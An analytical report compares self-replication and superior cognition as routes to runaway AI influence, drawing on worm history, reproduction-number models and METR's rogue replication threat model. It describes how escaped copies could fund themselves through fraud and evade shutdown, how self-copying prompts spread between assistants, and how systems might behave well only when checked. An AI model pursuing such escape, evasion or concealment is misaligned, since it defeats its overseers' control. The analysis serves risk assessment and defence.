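# Replication versus cognition as the driver of runaway AI influence

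## The two accounts and the terms they use

An artificial intelligence system that escaped human control could become hard to stop in at least two ways. It could spread to so many computers that nobody could find and clean them all, or it could plan so much better than its opponents that they would lose even if they knew exactly where it was. The replication account holds that the danger would come mainly from the number and spread of copies, while the cognition account holds that it would come mainly from one system's superior planning and problem-solving. Writers on AI risk often discuss both under the heading "loss of control", and the two might well occur together in a real disaster, so this section begins with two invented cases that separate them more cleanly than real events probably would.

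In the first case, a mediocre program runs on ten million machines. It can follow simple instructions and install itself on a badly protected device, but it loses track of any plan longer than a few steps and repeats its mistakes. It could still swamp websites with traffic, send spam and commit small frauds in enormous numbers, but it could not run a company or persuade a government to change a decision. Stopping it would be slow because there is no single site to shut down. Software makers would have to block it, and millions of owners would have to clean or discard their devices. However, a countermeasure that works against one copy would probably work against nearly all of them, which would give defenders a large advantage.

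Criminals have built networks of this size without AI. BadBox 2.0 was a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under someone else's command) of more than 10 million uncertified Android devices with pre-installed malware, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Its operators used it mainly for advertising fraud. Google updated its malware protection to block the associated apps and sued the operators in New York. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), is a closer match because it spread on its own. It appeared in late November 2008, and by January 2009 researchers estimated that it had reached almost nine million computers, according to SecurityWeek, which also judged that it could have done far more damage than it did. An industry working group thwarted Conficker's creator but could not disinfect the millions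 of machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. In a later post, Microsoft estimated that roughly 3.2 million computers were still infected.

Conficker was never fully removed, but this hardly mattered, because the worm depended on a person to decide what the infected machines should do, and defenders blocked that person's instructions from reaching them. An AI program would have some ability to decide for itself, and the extent of that ability would determine whether ten million machines running it were a nuisance or something worse.

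In the second case, a system runs in a single data centre and never copies itself, but it is better than any human expert at science, strategy and persuasion. It could find flaws in software, earn money, design new technology and advise powerful people, either through a network connection or through the people who read its answers. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* warns that an agent that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take control of crucial resources and institutions. In the extreme case, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all opposition combined.

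This system is physically the easier one to stop, because it runs in a known place and has an owner who can cut its power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, makes the same point about today's largest models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. It is less certain that anyone would order a shutdown, since the system might be making its owner rich, hiding what it was doing, or arguing persuasively to be left running for another week. However intelligent the system was, it would have no effect on the outside world if the building had no outside connection and nobody acted on its output.

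Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes an intermediate case. He asks readers to picture powerful AI as a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and he thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to (Fortune, 2026). Such a country would have both numbers and ability, and it could have them in one place. The number of AIs and how widely they are spread are therefore separate quantities, though the replication account tends to treat them as one.

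### Definitions

In this report, influence means the ability to change what happens in the world, including against opposition. Runaway influence feeds its own growth until those who would reverse it no longer can. Conficker fed its own growth for a while, but it was not runaway influence because its opponents could still contain what it did. "Loss of control" is a wider term. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, quotes an earlier definition: systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It also points out that people apply the phrase to anything from a chatbot evading a safety rule to a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown. Runaway influence belongs at the far end of that range.

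Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so companies guard them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer can no longer control who has them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

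A model on its own turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so it can act over many steps, for example by creating files, using websites or handing work to other agents.

A copy is one running instance of a model or agent that can act on its own. Weights stored on a disk are not a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly requires a self-replicating agent to deploy a complete, working replica, including its weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of AI populations, uses a slightly different concept, the "unit", which is an active AI system that can help to add further units. A unit need not be an exact duplicate, since a population might also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already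 running. A controller and its internal helpers count as one unit when they act as one system.

These counting rules matter because the number of machines can differ greatly from the number of copies. Nolan reports that researchers at Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter open-weight model across 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, to find out whether cheap hardware could run a useful model at all. The setup worked, but slowly, and it used 15 machines to run one copy. At the same ratio, the ten million machines of the first case would hold about 670,000 copies. A single data centre can hold many copies that have not "spread" in the ordinary sense.

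The last term is dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed the level of ability needed to cause severe harm. Propensity refers to whether a system would use that ability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both capability and propensity.

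Arguments about particular tests often mix the two. When Anthropic also tested whether models could spread through a small simulated network, Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The first objection doesn't apply if the question is what a model can do, because researchers find that out by telling it to try. The second is stronger, because a model that can enter machines without passwords may fail at protected ones. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after.

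### Two feedback loops

Each account rests on a process that could feed itself. In the first, one copy of an AI gets money or computing power and uses it to start another, and then both look for more. Copies also run out of funds, lose access or get shut down, so the population grows only while additions outpace removals. Even slow growth could be a problem. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study involving TV boxes, expect that a self-copying AI on household devices might take days to double in number but would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models are inclined to do, singles out self-proliferation because it could multiply every other threat.

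In the second loop, ability produces better methods or successors, and these raise ability. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as AI agents autonomously doing AI research to improve either the underlying models or their scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a dramatic acceleration among the paths AI progress could plausibly take before 2030, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This loop is also constrained, because experiments take time and computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

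In the replication loop, each new copy has the same limits as the system it was copied from, whereas the cognition loop can in principle continue without any new copies. Each loop also strengthens the other, which makes it hard to say which one is "the driver". A thousand copies can do research that makes the system smarter, and a smarter system is better at acquiring computers to run more copies.

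### A test for the driver

One way to define "driver" is to hold one factor fixed, vary the other, and see whether the outcome changes, as in an experiment. If a hundredfold increase in copies doesn't change the outcome but a modest gain in ability reverses it, then ability is the driver in that situation. It may not be the driver in others, because the result can depend on the starting point.

The answer can also be "both". If influence equals the number of copies multiplied by what each copy can achieve, ten copies that achieve 5 units each have an influence of 50, and doubling either figure raises it to 100. If either figure is zero, so is the influence, however large the other figure is. On this assumption, neither factor alone is responsible for the influence, just as neither the length nor the width of a field alone determines its area.

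Either replication or cognition could also be enough on its own. Suppose a system stays in operation if it scores 100 points, which it can earn by hiding copies where nobody looks or by persuading its owner to leave it on. The points add up, so 100 from either source is enough, even with none from the other. Defenders therefore have to limit both, whereas if the two scores were multiplied, reducing either one to zero would stop the system.

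Crawley and Tanaka's model illustrates the test with population growth. In the simplest version, which has no cooperation, the expected number of new copies is the number of copies times the chance that each one's attempt succeeds times the number added per success. Having more copies increases additions and losses in the same proportion, so whether the population grows depends on the copies' ability, not their number.

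Cooperation changes the result. In the paper's illustration, 16 copies working together have a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt to add more, but the population needs 20 per cent to hold steady, so it shrinks. Larger groups succeed slightly more often, so a population above about 463 grows, although no individual copy is any more able than before. By the paper's formula, a population of 100 also shrinks when groups of 16 succeed 10 per cent of the time. It would grow if the copies became able enough for groups of 16 to succeed 15 per cent of the time, or if their ability stayed the same and the population rose to 500. Neither change matters if defenders remove copies faster than the population could add them even if every attempt succeeded.

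These figures illustrate a toy model, and the paper makes no claim about whether any existing population is near such a threshold. Still, the example shows that even in a model of a few equations, the question of whether number or ability drives runaway influence may have no single answer.

### What depends on the answer

Someone worried about a mediocre program that replicates will want to test whether a model can obtain computing power and set up a working copy of itself, while someone worried about a highly intelligent system will test how long a plan it can carry out and how much it can contribute to AI research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to loss-of-control risk. A score of 80 per cent means little for assessing that risk unless the evaluation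 explains whether the tested skill would contribute to a feedback loop of replication or of AI research.

The two accounts also differ on what to protect. Under the replication account, defenders would secure model weights, cloud computing accounts, and the millions of neglected devices that could host a copy. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the effort shifts to the other two. Under the cognition account, defenders would focus on a few sites and a few people, and ask who can cut the power, who relies on the system's advice, and how much of the work on its successor the system does itself.

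*Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and cites a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Such a scale suits a spreading population fairly well, because the population would probably leave traces while still small, such as computing bills nobody can explain or instances nobody remembers starting. The system in the single data centre might leave none of these traces. There would only ever be one copy, and the signs worth watching would be inside the company that runs it, where research might move faster than the staff can account for or managers might stop overruling the system's recommendations.

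## What counts as replication, and when a population of copies grows

A claim that an AI system has "replicated itself" can refer to any of four achievements, which vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is copying the files that hold the model's weights, which any program with permission to write to a disk can do. Starting a working copy is harder, because it needs a machine with enough memory and the right software and tools. Starting a copy that can copy itself is harder still. A new instance may answer questions well but be unable to make another copy because it lacks the money, passwords or network access that its parent used. The hardest achievement is sustaining a population, in which copies produce successors at least as fast as they disappear.

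A population of copies can die out even when most attempts at copying succeed. Suppose 1,000 agents each try once to start a working copy and 900 succeed, but only one in ten of the new copies can make a working copy itself. Those 90 try in turn and produce 81 copies, of which about eight can copy, and the next generation numbers about seven. A test that stopped after the first attempt would record a 90 per cent success rate, although the line was about to die out. Crawley and Tanaka's counting rule would exclude the 810 first-generation copies that could not copy. Moving a running system to another machine or restarting it also leaves their count unchanged.

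### Weights, text files and prompts

It also matters what the system copies. A copy of the weights is the most self-sufficient kind, because it contains the model's abilities and can run without any company's permission. It is also the largest kind. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter, and it needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed. Switching off that hardware stops the copy, but the model can be restarted from a stored file. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it again and restart it, even after defenders have cleared every running instance.

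Many agents consist of much less data. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, keeps what is distinctive about each agent (its instructions, personality and notes) in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes, or one twenty-millionth of a terabyte. A separate model does the thinking, usually one that a company rents out by the request. Writers on AI safety have begun calling an agent a "personality self-replicator" if it copies such files to another server and gets them running there.

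An agent of this kind needs somewhere to run, access to a model and usually some way to pay, and each of these gives defenders a chance to stop it that they don't have against escaped weights. A model provider, hosting company or payment firm that can recognise the agents can cut off every one that uses its service. These measures are less effective if the agents can switch providers, and less effective still if an open-weight model is good enough to run them. It is also unclear how much of an agent survives a switch, since the same files on a weaker model might produce one that keeps its name and stated goals but can no longer follow a long plan.

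A self-copying prompt is smaller still. It is a passage of text that leads an AI system to reproduce the passage in its own writing, where another system may read it. The prompt itself doesn't run. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated one in 2024 and called it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. It spread among simulated email assistants that drew on earlier messages when they wrote new ones.

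*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested the idea in a harder setting. Each assistant worked for a different person and could not contact the others, so the text could spread only through documents that their users exchanged. In the larger simulations it still reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. The version in the main experiments relied on an outside server controlled by the attacker, which strict limits on outgoing connections would have blocked. Without the server, the text decayed with every hand-off because the assistants summarised it, paraphrased it or dropped parts of it.

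A prompt like this redirects systems that other people have already started and are paying for, rather than starting new ones. Its reach therefore depends on how much those systems read of one another's output. Defenders can remove it by deleting the text from messages and stored memories. They can also slow it by separating the systems, but that stops any useful work that depended on the connection.

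### The growth condition

The reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use to describe outbreaks, applies to all of these. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of how to contain changing systems, points out that researchers have long modelled malware in the same way. For AI, R is the average number of working new copies that one copy produces before its removal. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

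The speed of growth also depends on the generation time, the average interval between the start of a copy and the start of its successors. If generations proceed in step, a population that begins with N copies has N × Rⁿ copies after n generations. It has doubled when Rⁿ equals 2, which gives:

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

With a generation of five days and an R of 1.5, the population doubles in about 8.5 days and grows from one copy to 100,000 in a little over 28 generations, or about 142 days. The same growth takes 83 days at an R of 2 and about 600 days at an R of 1.1. If R is below 1, the population shrinks, but this can also be slow. At an R of 0.9, a population of 1,000 copies takes about 66 generations, or almost eleven months, to die out.

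These are averages, and a population that starts from one copy may die out before it grows. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, the line from a single copy dies out about 42 per cent of the time. Early extinction is more likely if, with the same average, a few copies produce many successors and most produce none. In the Poisson case, extinction is very unlikely if the population starts from ten independent copies.

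Crawley and Tanaka's simplest equation for R covers copies that act alone. In each period, a copy has a chance q of copying itself successfully, adds κ copies on average if it does, and faces a chance μ of removal. It lasts 1/μ periods on average, so R = κq/μ. If κ is 1, q is 0.3 and μ is 0.2, R is 1.5. Halving the removal rate would double R even if the copies got no better at reproducing. Defenders can stop growth without finding every copy, because preventing a third of successful copying or raising the removal rate by half would bring R down from 1.5 to 1.

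R therefore depends on a model's surroundings as well as on the model itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates three processes in how unsafe behaviour might spread between agents: an agent goes wrong on its own, others adopt its behaviour, and some recover. Wu and colleagues gave agents on four model set-ups another agent's half-finished unsafe work and told them to continue it. The agents carried out harmful actions in 40 to 95 per cent of these cases, against 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. But whether an agent receives such work depends on its surroundings. Under the default settings of one popular testing tool, data could pass between two supposedly separate runs, while another tool blocked a comparable attempt. The same model could therefore have an R above 1 in one company's network and below 1 in another's. The experiments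 tested exposure and response separately, and Wu and colleagues observed no self-sustaining outbreak.

No population of copies can grow forever, because the number of suitable machines is limited. Suppose that copies try suitable machines at random and fail whenever a machine already holds a copy. R then falls as the proportion of free machines shrinks, and growth stops when R reaches 1. With a starting R of 1.5, that happens when copies occupy a third of the suitable machines, so a stable population of 100,000 would need 300,000 suitable machines. For a worm, a suitable machine is one with a particular weakness. A copy of a large model also needs the right hardware, which far fewer machines have. Crawley and Tanaka leave this limit out of their model.

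### The malware record

Computer worms have passed an R of 1 many times without any AI, but they gained very little lasting influence. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet then. It repeatedly infected the same machines until they became extremely slow, which made it very noticeable, and administrators cleared most of it within days. Morris was convicted of a crime, and the lasting gain went to defenders, who got a permanent emergency response centre.

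Slammer, also known as Sapphire, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. It doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that pace, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm reached at least 75,000 machines, but it took about ten minutes to infect most of the vulnerable ones because its own traffic clogged networks and it kept trying machines that were already infected or immune. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled only every 37 minutes yet reached more than 359,000 machines, so speed was a poor guide to final size.

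The Slammer worm carried no instructions except to spread, but as side effects it caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of service. Many network operators began filtering its traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. Moore and colleagues observe that this relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. Microsoft had published a repair for the weakness six months earlier. Owners who had installed it were safe, but no response on the day could have made up for its absence on other machines.

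Conficker lasted far longer. Estimates of its size vary, partly with the date of the count. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) puts it at more than 10 million computers, while *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (Dark Reading, 2012) gives about 6.5 million at the time defenders cut off its command system. According to the Conficker Working Group (2010), the industry group that organised the effort, cutting it off required blocking more than 50,000 internet addresses a day and coordinating with over 100 countries, with less than three weeks to prepare.

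The number of infections declined slowly. Dark Reading reports that 1.7 million machines still carried the worm at the end of 2011, when it was still spreading to new ones, and Bekker estimates up to 500,000 in 2019. On those numbers, the population halved about every four years. Bekker also writes that the network was only used for a low-yield "scareware" campaign, which frightens people into paying for useless security software.

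Mirai appeared in 2016 and infected cheap connected devices such as cameras and home routers. It infected nearly 65,000 of them in its first 20 hours and settled at 200,000 to 300,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. It then climbed to a peak of 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, the study behind those figures, also found that variants evolved and competed with one another for vulnerable devices. People wrote the variants, but the population changed much as it would have if they had arisen by themselves, with versions that had run out of devices to infect giving way to versions that could infect new ones.

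Unlike the other three, Mirai gave its operators real power over particular targets. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* recounts how its floods of traffic temporarily crippled several well-known services, including the internet infrastructure company Dyn. The three men who created the original program pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017.

These programs could do only a few things, so their record is weak evidence that a spreading AI would be equally harmless. Conficker's lack of harm was also partly due to luck and its author's choices. A worm that erased its hosts on arrival would have done lasting damage whether or not anyone could send it new instructions.

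The more important difference is that AI copies might be able to adapt. One repair can lower an ordinary worm's R everywhere at once, and Mirai got past that limit only because people kept writing new versions. Copies that could find another way in by themselves might push R back above 1 after each repair, and laboratory experiments have already shown AI agents choosing different methods for different machines. Incomplete cleaning would then matter much more than it did with Conficker. An orphaned worm on half a million machines is a nuisance to their owners, but the same number of AI copies that kept looking for an opportunity could start to grow again when conditions changed.

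However, AI copies are much larger than typical malware and spread more slowly. Slammer gave defenders only a few minutes to respond, whereas the hypothetical population with a five-day generation needs 142 days to reach 100,000 copies. Human defenders can do a great deal in that time if they notice the spread. They would also be adapting, using AI systems that are probably better than the ones they are chasing. We can't predict the outcome from the four malware cases, because the program itself didn't learn in any of them.

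### Selection without a planner

The calculations so far treat all copies as alike, but real copies would differ, if only because they would keep different notes or someone had adjusted their settings. When copies pass on their differences, and some differences help them last or spread, the population's make-up changes without anyone planning it. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed variation, inheritance and unequal success as the three conditions for this, and none of them requires the copies to be alive.

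A population of 1,000 copies with an R of 0.9 might gain one variant with an R of 1.1, perhaps because a quirk in its instructions makes it cheaper to run. The total would still fall for about 35 generations, to about 53 copies, and anyone watching the total would think the problem nearly solved. By generation 66, however, one copy of the original type would remain, alongside about 540 of the variant. This would happen even though no copy wants to survive or knows it is competing. The calculation again uses averages, and in practice a lone variant with an R of 1.1 would die out by chance about four times in five. This kind of selection therefore needs luck or a steady supply of variants.

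The supply of variation for selection to work on depends on what is being copied. Model weights copy exactly, so their copies vary little unless someone retrains them. Assistants garble self-copying prompts, so useful changes get lost along with everything else. Agents made of text files are probably the best candidates for this sort of evolution, because their files copy exactly but are easy to edit, and the agents may edit them during ordinary work.

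Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a much broader claim in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It concerns all AI development, including systems that never leave their owners' control. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will vary in their goals and abilities.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy them, reuse their designs or imitate them.
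3. Some systems will spread more than others, whether because they are useful or because they are awkward to switch off.
4. Competition between companies and between armed forces will push people to hand over decisions and relax safety measures, so that natural selection may become the main influence on which systems spread.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any selfish intention.
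6. AI systems will come to surpass people in nearly every respect, and will then have little to gain from cooperating with them.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them. He finds that most of the reasons evolved creatures sometimes help each other would not lead AIs to help humans. For example, animals help their relatives and those who may return the favour, but humans are not related to AIs and would eventually have nothing to offer them.

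In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) accepts that AI systems vary, inherit traits and succeed unequally, but objects that the same is true of dogs. Dogs are mostly friendly because breeders have chosen which ones reproduce for thousands of years, and have seldom bred those that bite people. Boudry considers a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and argues that AI still meets that standard because people decide which models to develop and release. He also doesn't think that fierce competition between companies has to make their products dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety.

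This seems right about present products, but the comparison with breeding has a weakness. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and developers can likewise select only against the misbehaviour they notice. If some systems behave well only when somebody is checking, this selection will favour them over systems that misbehave openly. How much domestication protects people therefore depends on how well developers can inspect the systems they breed.

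Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called Hendrycks's argument fairly weak and pointed out that evolutionary forces are very slow compared with deliberate design. Hendrycks anticipated a similar objection, and replies that the number of generations is what counts and that AI systems could pass through a great many in a short time. But generations bring little change unless useful differences arise and get passed on, and a developer who retrains a model can change more in one step than blind selection would in hundreds. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes Hendrycks for offering a string of verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. It argues that a model would show how strong each force has to be.

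We shouldn't credit the selection argument with a conclusion that has other support. Many people expect an advanced AI to protect itself because it can't achieve a goal if it is switched off. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich set that reasoning aside in their journal article, also called *The Selfish Machine*, because it has nothing to do with selection. It requires only a single system that can plan.

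The argument from natural selection is stronger for copies that have already escaped. Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs competing in a truly Darwinian environment could become dangerous, and a rogue population would be feral in his sense, since no person would decide which copies multiplied. Less capable copies would face the same selection pressure. But the population has to last long enough for that pressure to matter. In the example above, with five days per generation, the useful variant needed eleven months to grow from one copy to about 540. AI companies would probably have released several deliberately improved models in that time.

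## The argument that escaped copies could become unstoppable

Conficker stayed on hundreds of thousands of machines for a decade and did very little with them. The fullest public argument that escaped AI systems would do more is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024 for METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Rogue replication means a population of AI agents that sustains and multiplies itself outside human control. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with defining this as a distinct class of threat. The argument needs five things to happen in turn:

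1. A capable model gets loose, because someone steals its weights, its developer publishes them, or the model gets them out itself.
2. Its copies earn money.
3. They spend the money on computing power and run more copies, until the population is large.
4. The authorities try to shut the population down and fail.
5. The population does serious harm.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population. This doesn't show that such a population is likely, because a step can be unlikely even if nothing decisive prevents it. If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 17 per cent chance. But the sequence could start again with every capable model that gets loose, so a low chance per model would not be very reassuring.

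### How large a population METR had in mind

METR based its income estimate on business email compromise, an existing crime in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. Rogue agents with 5 per cent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 5 per cent is an assumption used to show what a modest success would be worth, so it isn't evidence of how likely that success is.

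Hardware is harder to get without a legal identity. The authors did not think this would stop rogue agents, partly because ordinary shops sell gaming cards, which made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running AI models. After talking to specialists about shutdown, they concluded that competent agents spread over many sites could probably keep most of them hidden.

METR describes the size of such a population in human-equivalents, the number of people whose work it could match. Converting a sum of money into human-equivalents takes several more guesses. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the agents earn $200 million a year and spend all of it on renting Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, at $2.50 an hour. That pays for about 9,000 chips running all year. Suppose also that each chip runs two agents, and that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour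 of a skilled person's. Agents can work 168 hours a week and people work about 40, so the population does the work of about 76,000 people. If the agents are a tenth as productive, the figure is 7,600. Either figure would be very large for a criminal organisation, but many legitimate companies are larger.

### Moving the copies and paying for them

Large models are hard to move unnoticed and need a lot of hardware to run. Outside experts raised both problems in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, after the nonprofit Palisade Research got models to copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable machines. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much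 hardware to feasibly replicate itself at present. A model with five trillion parameters would take up about 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, about 84 times as much as the 119 or so gigabytes of weights in Palisade's experiment.

This is a good objection to the idea of a secret model slipping out of its developer's data centre unnoticed, but it has less force against open-weight models, which people download every day for ordinary reasons. A rogue population would still need hardware to run on, which creates a trade-off. Copies small enough for household devices are easy to hide but not very capable, while the most capable ones need equipment that few places have. METR's scenario depends on models in between, capable enough to earn their running costs and small enough to run on hardware that wouldn't attract attention. That range widens as small open-weight models improve.

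Copies also have to earn more than they cost, and they would compete with companies that run AI agents for profit and can sign contracts, open bank accounts and buy hardware in bulk. Competition among such companies should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power it uses, leaving a rogue population little or nothing to spend on new copies. The rogue population would have the advantage of no owner taking a profit, and it could turn to crime, as METR assumed. But human criminals can use the same models and would target the same victims.

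### Defenders with AI of their own

Richard Ngo, who doubts the selection argument, also doubts this one. He argues that rogue AIs of roughly human ability would have to operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people trying to find them. The more work they did and the more money they spent, the easier they would be to detect. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other AIs and could presumably set some of them to hunt for the rogue ones.

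Wijk thinks complete removal would still be difficult. In comments he posted in June 2024, five months before METR's article, he pointed out that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate, even with enormous resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an institutional reason to expect the same of AI agents: nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems a population might occupy. Agents that an organisation believes it has retired could carry on as a "shadow population", and outsiders could still trace their actions to that organisation.

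Defenders might also suspect the wrong culprit at first. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research institute RAND, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. A government that suspected a rival state might spend the first days preparing to retaliate instead of cleaning infected machines.

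Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what a government could do if a globally distributed AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. The options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialised AI tools. The pulse and the shutdown would do enormous damage, so no sensible government would use either against agents that were committing fraud. A population of escaped copies could last a long time because removing the last ones would do more harm than tolerating them.

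*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that reliable replication would make shutting down servers ineffective and could make the loss of control permanent. But shutting down servers would still lower the reproduction number, R, and might bring it below 1. For the loss to be permanent, R would have to recover to 1 or more after every countermeasure, including those that defenders had not yet invented. Wijk defends only the more modest claim that rogue AIs of about human level might be difficult to shut down fully.

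### The copies' share of the world's computing power

Ngo also objects that survival would not be enough for rogue AIs to stay relevant. They would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers improve their models, with far less computing power.

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them. The five developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the total, so the objection can't depend on their having all of it.

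| Rogue population's chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the 16 million running | OpenAI's chips for each rogue chip |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (the $200 million example) | 0.06% | 189 |
| 160,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 800,000 | 5% | 2 |

Wijk declined to predict that rogue AIs would get 5 per cent of the supply. He expected the world to shut them out of most of it, and to get better at doing so over time. Even 1 per cent, or 160,000 chips, would cost about $3.5 billion a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. If $200 million is a twentieth of the email fraud market, the whole market is worth $4 billion, and rogue agents would have to take over nearly all of it to cover the rent.

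Escaped copies would also have few suppliers of computing power to choose from. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. A buyer might get a few thousand chips without dealing with these companies, but getting hundreds of thousands that way would be much harder. The estimate covers only AI chips in data centres, so gaming cards would add to the supply, although they are less suited to running large models.

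The objection is weaker if we look at absolute amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, when it had already released GPT-4, and 386,000 a year later. A rogue population with 160,000 could therefore do a good deal of research, though two years late. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026, so if the population stayed at 160,000 chips, its share would fall from 1 per cent to a third of 1 per cent within a year.

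Rogue agents might avoid the research altogether by switching to each new open-weight model as it came out. This would keep them within about a year of the frontier but never put them ahead. It might not even preserve the population in any meaningful sense, since the new model might not pursue the same goals as the old one.

All of this assumes that the developers keep advancing. If governments paused the development of frontier models, rogue AIs would have time to catch up. Ngo replies that a world capable of enforcing a pause could also easily throttle rogue agents. Others in the same discussion were less sure, because AI companies have employees, which makes them easier to track than rogue AIs. One of them guessed that having fairly powerful AIs in the wild would make a serious attempt to slow down 20 per cent less likely to work. If that is roughly right, even a rogue population too small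 to matter during a race could be a major obstacle to ending it.

### Why METR gave the threat lower priority

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, but it still gave lower priority to a capability threshold specific to it, meaning a level of ability at which a developer is supposed to add safeguards. Wijk's earlier comments help to explain why. He thought an AI with the skills to survive in the wild would probably need further abilities, many more resources, or an existing role in somewhere like the armed forces before it could take over or even cause significant damage. He also didn't consider disaster caused by "somewhat dumb" replicating agents a key threat to focus on.

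An AI with those further abilities would be dangerous before it escaped. While still at its developer, it would have better hardware than an escaped copy, and people would already have given it access to important systems. A threshold designed to catch escape would therefore add little to one designed to catch sabotage or the automation of AI research.

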